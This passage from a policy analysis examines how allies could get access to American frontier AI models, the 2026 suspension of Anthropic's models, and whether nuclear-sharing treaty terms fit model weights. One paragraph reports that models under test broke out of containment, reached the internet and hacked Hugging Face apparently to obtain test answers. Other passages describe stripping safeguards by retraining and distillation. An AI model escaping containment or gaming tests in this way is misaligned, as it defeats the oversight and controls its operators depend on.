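Britain has no legal right to this access; developers let the institute test their models voluntarily. The European Union's AI Office has the legal power to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under the EU's AI Act, but RUSI notes that companies are reluctant to give it access because it is also their regulator. The US government's access is voluntary too. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to submit their models for 30 days of testing before general release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also puts the US government ahead of every other partner, and a classified threshold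 determines which models it covers.

### Possession of the weights

An ally that possesses the weights can run the model on its own computers, if it has enough of them, and the supplier can't cut off the ally's access. The ally can study how the model works inside, train it further on secret documents without showing them to the supplier, and remove the safeguards. Anyone who stole the weights could do the same.

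Possession also makes it harder to give an ally a safer version of a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Some of Fable 5's safeguards came from training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Others were *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check the conversation and block harmful parts. An ally with the weights could leave the classifiers off, and could probably weaken the refusals with further training. A government that agreed to share Fable 5's weights would therefore have to assume it was sharing the abilities of Mythos 5.

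Some developers publish their weights, so any government can already possess those models. For instance, Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. But the leading American developers do not publish the weights of their best models, and no allied government is publicly known to hold those weights in a form it could copy or alter. A secret arrangement is possible, since governments have also said little about their nuclear exchanges.

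In the first AI trial under AUKUS, at Upavon in England, the armed forces of Australia, Britain and the United States exchanged AI models, retrained models in flight and used a swarm of machines to find and track military targets, according to Shephard Media's *UK plays host to inaugural AUKUS Pillar 2 AI and autonomy trial*. These models were tools for a particular military job, and sharing them is much less risky than sharing a general model that can write software and plan a cyberattack.

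### Sealed machines and shared methods

A supplier could also put a locked machine in the ally's data centre. The machine would store the weights encrypted, and only its protected chips could decrypt them. The ally would guard and power the machine, and could keep its queries hidden from the supplier. Britain plans to make sealed reactor modules for Australia's submarines, which Australia would similarly use without opening.

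If the machine needed regular permission to keep running, the supplier could switch it off by withholding that permission. If it could run indefinitely without contact, the ally could count on using the model, but the supplier could not shut it off. A permit that lasted a year might suit both, since the ally would have time to find a replacement. Someone who stole the machine would at first have only encrypted weights. But a skilled team could attack the hardware in private for as long as it liked, and after one success it could make any number of copies.

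The United States could instead share the method of training a model and let the ally produce its own weights. The method includes how developers choose and prepare data, the programs and settings they use, and what they learned from failed experiments. The ally would need a lot of computing power and skilled staff, and its model might turn out worse than the American one. But it could keep improving that model after the sharing stopped, which is hard to do with weights alone. Weights also become outdated quickly. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had Mythos 5.1 by early September. A stolen method could help a thief build several generations of models, so an American official might reasonably guard it more closely than any one set of weights.

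Britain and Ukraine have agreed to build models jointly. Their *Joint declaration of intent* provides for "co-developed models, secure data and compute pathways, and joint assurance". Partners who develop a model together both learn how it was made, so neither has to ask the other for the method.

| Form of access | Who runs the computers | Who can switch the model off | What the ally can inspect or alter | What a thief could take from the ally |
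|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer or a cloud company | The developer, the cloud company or the US government | Its own instructions and the answers | Passwords, questions and answers |
| Safety testing | Usually the developer | The developer or the US government | How the model behaves with some safeguards off | A less restricted login and notes on weaknesses |
| Possession of the weights | The ally | Only the ally | Everything | A complete working copy |
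| Sealed machine | The ally, under the supplier's technical controls | The ally, and the supplier if the machine needs its permission | Its own instructions and the answers | An encrypted copy |
| Training method | The ally | Only the ally | Everything in the model it trains | The method and the ally's own weights |

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, it received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology, had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

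Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. That evening Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC. Customers had never held a copy of the model, so there was nothing to recover from them.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that it most likely rested on a 2018 export law. Under that law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to shut out the citizens of every foreign country at once.

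The allies had done nothing to cause the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The dispute was about an American company's product, but a British agency that had followed every rule still lost the model.

Accounts give different dates for the end of the suspension because access came back in stages:

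- On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations.
- On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models, 18 days after it had imposed them.
- On 1 July Fable 5 became available again to users around the world.

Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which of them could have it, even though the controls had gone. According to Chatham House, the European Union had been offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. Britain's AI Security Institute had Mythos 5 by 28 July at the latest, when it found a security incident involving the model (AI Security Institute, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). By then the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models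 from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). The end of the formal controls therefore did not give allies a free choice of American models.

Foreign governments had little part in restoring access. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at a G7 summit in France during the suspension, but RUSI says they did not discuss the order. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country "can be unplugged overnight" if it relies on others for its technology.

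The US government evidently agrees with Retailleau about its own forces. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the order says that no company may be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that Washington then made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum forbids any supplier to do to the United States.

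The ability to switch a model off can also protect people. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic controlled access to Fable 5, it could install the classifier before anyone used the model again. If an ally had held its own copy, Anthropic could not have forced the ally to install it.

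### The block on British testers

The AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's June launch. In September, Anthropic left the institute out of testing for a new model, Mythos 5.1. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

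An explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American policy on computer security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official also described the policy, so the evidence for the block is good.

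The American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, which is sensible if a model can find flaws in those systems. The official also said that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier record unless American testers had always gone first and the British had followed before release. But in September, Mythos 5.1 was released to a set of American organizations while British testers were still waiting.

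On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that companies could again show the institute their models before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The evidence for the reversal is thinner than the evidence for the block because it comes from one newspaper. Butcher, relying on the same newspaper, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and lists Google DeepMind among the companies concerned.

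Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while the other reports describe a request. The difference mattered little in practice, because Anthropic appears to have complied and, after June, had good reason to think an order might follow if it refused. The request was quieter than the June order and lasted longer. British testers were shut out for at least a month. They could examine Mythos 5.1 later, but they had missed the chance to find a problem before anyone used it.

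### The September partnership

Two days before Politico's report, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met President Trump at the United Nations in New York. Burnham announced in his UN speech that week that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026).

The partnership covers AI and *autonomy*, meaning machines that can act without constant human control. It brings together the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They are to work on protecting critical infrastructure and on trusted systems that both countries' forces can use together, for example at sea and in the air (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026).

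British and American drones can share a picture of the same stretch of sea without either country holding the weights of the other's best models. The partnership may lead to closer sharing later, but its announced aims are about making military systems work together. The White House was withholding new models from British testers the same week Burnham announced the partnership.

### How far 2026 resembles 1946

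The Economist's comparison of the June order with the McMahon Act is apt in some ways. Both measures treated close allies like any other foreigners and shut out people who had contributed to the work. In 2026 those people included the British testers who had just helped to check Fable 5.

The 1946 ban was much harder to undo than the June order. Only Congress could relax the ban, which took twelve years, whereas the Commerce Department imposed the June order by letter and lifted it the same way 18 days later. A closer nuclear parallel to the June order is the 1960s, when American officials reportedly narrowed the exchange of designs with Britain and later widened it again without any change in the law. Allies in that position face the constant possibility of a short ban more than a long one, and even a short ban could do serious damage if it came during a cyberattack.

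Britain also had to build its own bomb before nuclear cooperation resumed. Fable 5 became available again after Anthropic satisfied the American government, and no ally had to prove it could build a rival model.

An ally that wanted to follow Britain's example would start from a weaker position than Britain did. The scientists who built the British bomb had learned a great deal at Los Alamos, and they kept that knowledge despite the McMahon Act. British users of Fable 5 had learned what the model could do, but not how Anthropic had made it. According to RUSI, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced at about the time of the June order that it would design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain.

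## Whether the agreement's terms would work for model weights

The United States could protect Britain against another order like that of June 2026 by giving it the weights of a frontier model, on terms copied from the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Since 1958 the two countries have shared some of the most dangerous knowledge there is and kept it from spreading further.
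2. Model weights are like that knowledge in the respects that matter.
3. The two governments could impose similar terms on weights and enforce them.
4. Therefore the United States could share weights with a close ally at an acceptable risk.

The Agreement treats designs, reactors and finished weapons very differently, so its record is of little use as a guide to sharing model weights until it is clear which of these the weights resemble.

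### Weights compared with designs, weapons and reactors

Britain received American blueprints for the W28 warhead in 1958, but engineers still had to adapt the design to British rules and factories, and the warhead entered service about three years later. Model weights don't need to be adapted in this way. An ally with suitable computers could probably have a copied model running within days, as capable as the original, even if nobody there knew how the developer had trained it.

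Model weights are closer to a finished warhead than to a design, and Article V.B forbids either government to transfer a finished warhead. Training methods are closer to design information, because an ally that learned them would still need chips, data and months of work by people experienced enough to tell which steps matter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists research ideas alongside weights as the most sensitive information in AI. If the Agreement's terms were applied literally to AI, American engineers could teach the British to train a frontier model but could not give them a trained one.

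One objection is that an AI model isn't a weapon. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes AI as a general-purpose technology whose most common uses are likely to be commercial or, in the armed forces, tasks such as supporting decisions. The treaty's wording supports this objection, because it defines an atomic weapon as a device mainly meant to serve as one. But in practice the ban also prevents either country from receiving a working weapon that it could not have finished itself. Mythos 5 is skilled at exploiting software flaws, so it would give whoever held it a ready means of attack, even if it also had other uses.

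The same article observes that even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This helps the case for sharing, because the United States could offer a model one generation behind its best, which the ally would still find useful and which would do less damage if someone stole it.

Supporters of sharing can also point out that weights are useless without computing power, and that the best chips are scarce. On this view, access to chips limits the use of weights much as access to plutonium limits the use of a bomb design. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the supply of chips even more concentrated than that of nuclear technology. Many steps in chipmaking depend on one to three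 companies, whereas each nuclear-related good that supplier countries control has six to 59 manufacturers.

The scarcity of chips mainly affects training. Running one copy of a finished model takes a small fraction of the chips that trained it, and a thief might rent or smuggle that many. Scarcity would still limit how many copies a thief or an ally could run at once. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, reports that Europe has about a tenth of the American computing power for AI. A European government might therefore hold the weights but be unable to run enough copies for its armed forces and hospitals, while a thief who wanted to break into one bank would need far fewer.

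Sealed hardware is a better answer, because it would make the weights more like the closed reactor modules that Britain plans to supply to Australia. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a chip's built-in software could locate the chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places, which is enough to tell whether it is still in the right country. The software could also stop the chip from working unless it regularly received a fresh cryptographic signature, allow it to run models but prevent it from training them, and disable it if someone opened it. Some of the underlying security features already exist in commercial chips.

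The proposal aims to stop chip smuggling, not to share models with allies, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that these measures are "not intended to achieve perfect security". Losing a few chips matters little if the aim is to keep a terrorist group from collecting thousands. But a single security failure could be enough to lose control of model weights, because the thief could copy them without limit and the ally might never find out.

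| What the ally receives | What it needs to make use of it | Nearest nuclear counterpart | How the Mutual Defence Agreement treats the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Chips, data, skilled staff and months of work | Design information | Allows the exchange if the originating party finds it necessary |
| Weights | Computing power | A complete weapon | Forbids the transfer |
| Weights in a sealed machine | Electricity, and perhaps the supplier's continuing permission | A naval reactor | Allows the sale |

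So the nuclear analogy fails for bare weights, at least if they are compared with warhead designs. It holds fairly well for training methods, and for sealed machines it depends on how secure the seal is.

### Whether the secrets would stay secret

The Agreement has kept the two countries sharing nuclear knowledge, but it is harder to judge how well it has protected that knowledge, because governments have reasons to hide leaks. Its defenders can argue that American officials know much more about any leaks than the public does, and that these officials agreed in 2024 to remove the end date on transfers of material. They would have been very unlikely to agree if they thought British laboratories were losing American secrets.

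This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards have been good enough for warhead designs, but a stolen design does limited harm by itself. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb in 1945 but, even with a huge state programme, did not test one until 1949. A thief with model weights and some chips could use the model the same week. If Britain guarded weights as well as it has guarded warhead designs, each failure would do more harm and leave less time to respond.

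However, weights go out of date. Anthropic had a successor to Mythos 5 within about three months. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that copying a capability usually gets cheaper after one developer has shown that it is possible, because of better hardware, more efficient methods and shared know-how. A secret that others will soon work out for themselves may need protection for a year or two, rather than the decades a warhead design needs.

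That point is strong for the long run, but three months is plenty of time to attack a power grid. People who hold stolen weights can also train the model further and raise its abilities well beyond what tests at its release revealed, as Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*.

How much protection weights need depends on who might try to steal them. Security is usually measured on a scale of five levels, SL1 to SL5, that the American research institute RAND published in 2024. A developer at SL3 could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but stopping a determined state takes SL4 or SL5. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, no company had reached SL3. Companies may have improved since, but Geoffrey Irving thought this year that they could not keep an adversarial country from stealing their models, which suggests that they are still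 short of the top of the scale. RAND's researchers thought that no company could reach SL5 without a lot of government help.

An ally might use this weakness to argue for sharing, but the argument works only while American security is bad. If a hostile state can already steal the weights in California, a well-guarded copy at Aldermaston adds little danger. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of theft is 50 per cent at the developer and 5 per cent at the British site, and that the two risks are independent. Sharing then raises the total chance from 50 per cent to 52.5. If the developer cuts its own risk to 5 per cent, sharing raises the total from 5 per cent to almost 10. But while its security is bad, the United States also has the most reason to fix it before sending weights abroad.

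Guards would also have to prevent the model itself from breaking out. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that in July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to their test. Anthropic then searched its past tests and found three cases in which its models had got into outside organizations' systems. In both companies' tests, faulty or badly configured containment had left a way out. The security articles of the Mutual Defence Agreement don't address this risk, because weapon blueprints can't leave a site on their own.

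### A draft agreement on weights

The US government would need weights to share before it could sign a similar agreement. It controlled the warhead designs it gave Britain in 1958, but frontier models belong to companies. There is a precedent for sharing through a company, since Washington authorized Westinghouse to sell Britain the reactor for its first nuclear submarine and to supply the know-how. But Westinghouse was selling one product for a good price, while an AI developer would be giving up a copy of its main asset, which a leak in Britain could expose to every competitor.

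Zelikow and colleagues think the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, gives the US president enough authority to make companies take part in defence work on AI, but they advise against relying on nationalization or "blunt coercion". Belfield expects buying the companies out to cost trillions of dollars and seizing them to meet fierce legal and political resistance. A contract is more realistic. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from an American think tank, recommends that the US Department of Energy buy its own computing power and negotiate with developers for access to frontier models, so that government researchers can study them in secure environments. The same department already manages the American side of the nuclear exchange. A developer that had agreed to such terms at Los Alamos might accept them at a British site for more money.

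The table sets out what an agreement could then contain, if it followed the Mutual Defence Agreement as closely as the technology allows.

| Term | Draft clause for weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The ally contributes to mutual defence and has shown that it can guard, test and run a frontier model | The defence condition carries over, but the substantial progress test fails |
| Necessity finding | For each model, the president finds that the ally needs the weights, that hosted access would not be enough, and that the risk is reasonable | Carries over |
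| Security floor | The ally protects the weights against state attackers, to a standard that both governments update every year, and admits inspectors | Needs technical enforcement |
| Third-country rule | The ally does not pass on the weights, altered versions of them, or models trained on their answers | Needs technical enforcement |
| Permitted uses | The ally uses the model for defence and safety testing, and retrains it only with permission | Needs technical enforcement |
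| Reciprocity | Each side shares the flaws it finds and lets the other use its improvements | Carries over, with an exception for improvements that contain secrets |
| Notice | Either side may leave on a year's notice, and new models keep arriving during that year | Carries over only with the added duty to keep supplying |
| Return | The ally deletes every copy when the agreement ends | Fails, except for sealed machines |

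If an AI equivalent of the substantial progress test required an ally to be able to build a frontier model alone, probably no American ally would pass. Governments in some 46 countries are funding about 135 national AI projects, according to Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026). But Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) doubts that the next large advance in AI's hacking ability will come from outside the United States or China.

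The test also couldn't serve its original purpose. Congress used it to make sure that sharing did not create a new nuclear power, but giving an ally weights always creates a new holder of a frontier model. The test could only be whether the new holder would be careful. Britain would do well by that standard because its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023. But being careful is a looser standard than already having nuclear weapons, and later governments could stretch it to cover any ally they wanted to please.

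The necessity finding would be easier to apply to model weights than it may seem, because Congress reviews only the agreement and its amendments, not each exchange. Its review of the 2014 amendment took 60 session days, long enough for a frontier model to lose its lead. Exchanges under the agreement can happen much faster. After the treaty took effect in 1958, the two sides held their first exchange of designs about a week after officials had proposed it to Eisenhower. An AI agreement could work the same way, with one long review at the start and a quick presidential finding for each new model.

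The finding should also be harder to make for weights than it was for designs. Britain could hardly improve its warheads without seeing designs, but an official who wants to summarize reports can use a model that stays on American computers. Britain would need to hold the weights only for a few purposes, such as work on British secrets that it will not show to a foreign company, or cyber defence that must keep running if the supplier cuts the connection.

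The Mutual Defence Agreement relies on a minimum security standard dating from August 1958 and, for sensitive unclassified material, on a promise to match the originating party's protection. Neither would be enough for model weights. A standard fixed at one date would fall behind as attackers improved, and matching would mean copying AI companies' defences, which may themselves be too weak. The EU–UK agreement on classified information has some of the terms that an agreement on weights would need. It limits access to people with security clearance and requires secure storage, as *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) explains in discussing how governments could exchange information about dangerous AI capabilities. Those rules suit documents, but weights would also need protections such as computers cut off from the internet and limits on how fast anyone can copy data out.

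Under an AI agreement, somebody would also have to check that the weights were held securely. The nuclear treaty gives neither side a right to inspect, and after decades of shared work the two governments may not feel they need one. An AI agreement would start without that history. RAND outlines several ways to enforce security standards on AI developers, including direct regulation, a government programme that authorizes developers for federal use, and a consortium of companies that certifies its members. Any of these could supply the standard for an ally's data centre, but only the two governments could grant access to each other's inspectors.

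High security would also burden staff. Belfield writes that people at secret American facilities usually work in cramped rooms without windows, leave their phones outside and answer questions about their money and private lives. British warhead designers expect conditions like these, but most AI researchers do not, and many could take a job elsewhere.

The third-country rule would be hard to police. An ally could break it without sending the weights anywhere, by asking the model millions of questions and training a second model on the answers. This method, *distillation*, can pass on many of the original's abilities. Unlike an adapted American warhead, a distilled model might contain no recognizable trace of its source, so the clause would have to mention distilled models explicitly. The United States would also have to rely largely on trust or on records of how the ally used the original.

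The two governments would disagree over those records. A rule on permitted uses is hard to enforce if nobody can see the uses, but one of Britain's main reasons for wanting the weights would be to keep its questions from the Americans. Encrypted logs that neither government could open alone might satisfy both. On a sealed machine, the chips could also block retraining, which would stop the ally from removing the model's safeguards. With bare weights, the supplier would have to rely on the ally's promise not to remove them. Zelikow and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights of an openly published model can strip out its safeguards, or train it on virology papers until it is better at teaching people to make biological weapons. An allied government would be very unlikely to train a model for that purpose, but it might well remove the safeguards for legitimate military work, and a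 thief could then steal the version without them.

An agreement on model weights could be formally reciprocal, as the nuclear treaty is, because both countries can take on duties to share even if they don't share equally. Britain could offer its testers' findings, much as Aldermaston offers a second opinion on American warheads. It is doubtful that this would be enough, since the White House kept new models from British testers for weeks in the autumn of 2026 despite their record. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Britain should build the leverage it needs to secure guaranteed long-term access. This may be hard. In Belfield's survey of what allies could contribute, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have companies that the chip industry can't do without, whereas Britain's main contributions are skilled people and a long history of sharing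 intelligence.

A binding promise to one ally might also help the United States regain some trust abroad. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when the Snowden leaks revealed American surveillance, and saw foreign customers turn against American technology companies. He thinks the June order has revived that distrust. Other allies, however, could take the promise as proof that they rank lower.

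The right to use each other's improvements would need an exception. If British engineers improved a model by retraining it on secret reports, they could not safely send it back, because models can memorize parts of their training data and reproduce them later.

A year is a much larger part of a model's useful life than of a warhead's, so if the US gave a year's notice and sent nothing more, Britain would end the year with a model several versions old. To protect Britain, an agreement on weights would have to require the US to keep supplying new models throughout the notice period. The Mutual Defence Agreement contains no such duty for designs, and even with that duty, a president could use the finding on risk to stop sharing.

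The agreement's return clause would be nearly useless for weights shared outside a sealed machine. An ally could hand over its computers and keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that it had not. Unlike a warhead design, though, the old weights would lose most of their value within a year or two. A sealed machine could be a better way to end an ally's access, since it would stop working when its last permit ran out.

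Five of the eight terms would therefore work for model weights only with technical help or substantial rewriting, and nearly all of that help depends on sealed machines that resist a skilled attacker. The premise that similar terms could be imposed is correct in that the two governments could write them, but whether they could enforce them depends more on chip design than on law.

### Rival proposals and critics of the comparison

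Other proposals for sharing frontier AI among allies seldom consider the 1958 treaty. Zelikow and colleagues come closest, recalling the arguments over sharing nuclear secrets between 1942 and 1963, when the American partnership with Britain was "torn before it was eventually patched up", but they do not name the agreement that repaired it. Belfield, arguing for an allied project, mentions Polaris and Trident, which Britain bought under separate sales agreements, and names Fuchs as the case people have in mind when they worry about allied security. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write for scholars of nuclear disarmament and do not mention the treaty either.

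Belfield's plan is the only one of these that includes sending weights abroad. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would jointly pay for a huge computing centre on American soil, and American agencies would be in charge of its security. Members could use the resulting models over the internet. If security was good enough, the project could instead send the weights to licensed companies or public bodies in each country. Monitors would check that these recipients did not copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into the models. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations.

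The comparison with reactor fuel makes sharing weights look safer than it is, because the fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb and a power station uses it up, while weights arrive ready for use and never run out. But the plan deals with ownership better than a treaty between two governments could, because the companies would be partners from the start and would know the terms before they trained the model. It would also give allies some influence over development. Belfield expects the United States would make the decisions and the allies would be able to complain or leave, somewhat as in the F-35 fighter programme, where partners' contributions affect how much technology they receive and how soon.

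Zelikow and colleagues want a small group of governments, beginning with the American and British institutes that test AI, to study together what enemies could do with the most advanced models and to prepare defences. They would not automatically admit the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Joint study is more modest than sharing weights, but it would give an ally much of what it needs to protect itself. It still depends on American goodwill, as the British testers discovered in September.

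They also think it "premature and unwise" to draw on atomic analogies that divide countries into haves and have-nots, because the countries that have frontier AI have not yet settled how their governments relate to the companies that control it. This is a good objection to copying the Mutual Defence Agreement now. By 1958, Congress had spent twelve years deciding who could hold American nuclear secrets and on what terms. The United States has no comparable law for frontier models, so an ally would be agreeing to rules that Congress has not yet written.

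Other critics of the nuclear comparison object to global regimes. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues against an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the AI Frontiers article argues against a worldwide regime to stop AI from spreading. Such a regime needs something like plutonium, which its members control and nobody else can get. The article argues that AI has no such ingredient, since chips get smuggled and rivals will learn to make them. An agreement between two friendly governments only requires each to protect what the other has sent, so it doesn't depend on controlling the world's supply. The criticism does matter for the third-country rule, because without scarce materials there is no second barrier if that rule fails.

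Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that an ally receives an American model only after the developer has made the important decisions about what to train it on, which behaviour to reward and how fast to proceed. This objection applies almost as much to an ally that holds the weights as to one that has hosted access. British scientists could redesign an American warhead around their own safety rules, but an ally that found a tendency to deceive in a finished model might not be able to train it out, or to tell whether it had succeeded.

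They propose that middle-sized countries pool their computing power, energy, data and researchers to build frontier models. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), which makes a similar case, counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. New techniques allow data centres in several countries to train one model together. Chips are the weak point. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that pooling Europe's computing power would not increase it, that a substantial gap with the United States will probably last through 2030, and that nobody has yet shown the most promising of these techniques working at the scale of the largest models. A partnership might therefore produce a model that its members could trust and control but that lagged behind the American ones. This would be a problem chiefly in cyber defence,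 where the attacker may have the better model.

Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, says that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology at the expense of sovereignty, but that Britain can develop AI without giving up either its autonomy or the alliance. The nuclear partnership is a mixed precedent. Britain kept its own designers and sole authority to fire, but the London Review of Books reports that David Manning, a former ambassador to Washington, told a parliamentary committee in 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" how Britain would defend itself if the Americans ended nuclear cooperation. Training methods would give Britain more autonomy than weights would, because it could keep using the methods to build new models after the Americans stopped helping.
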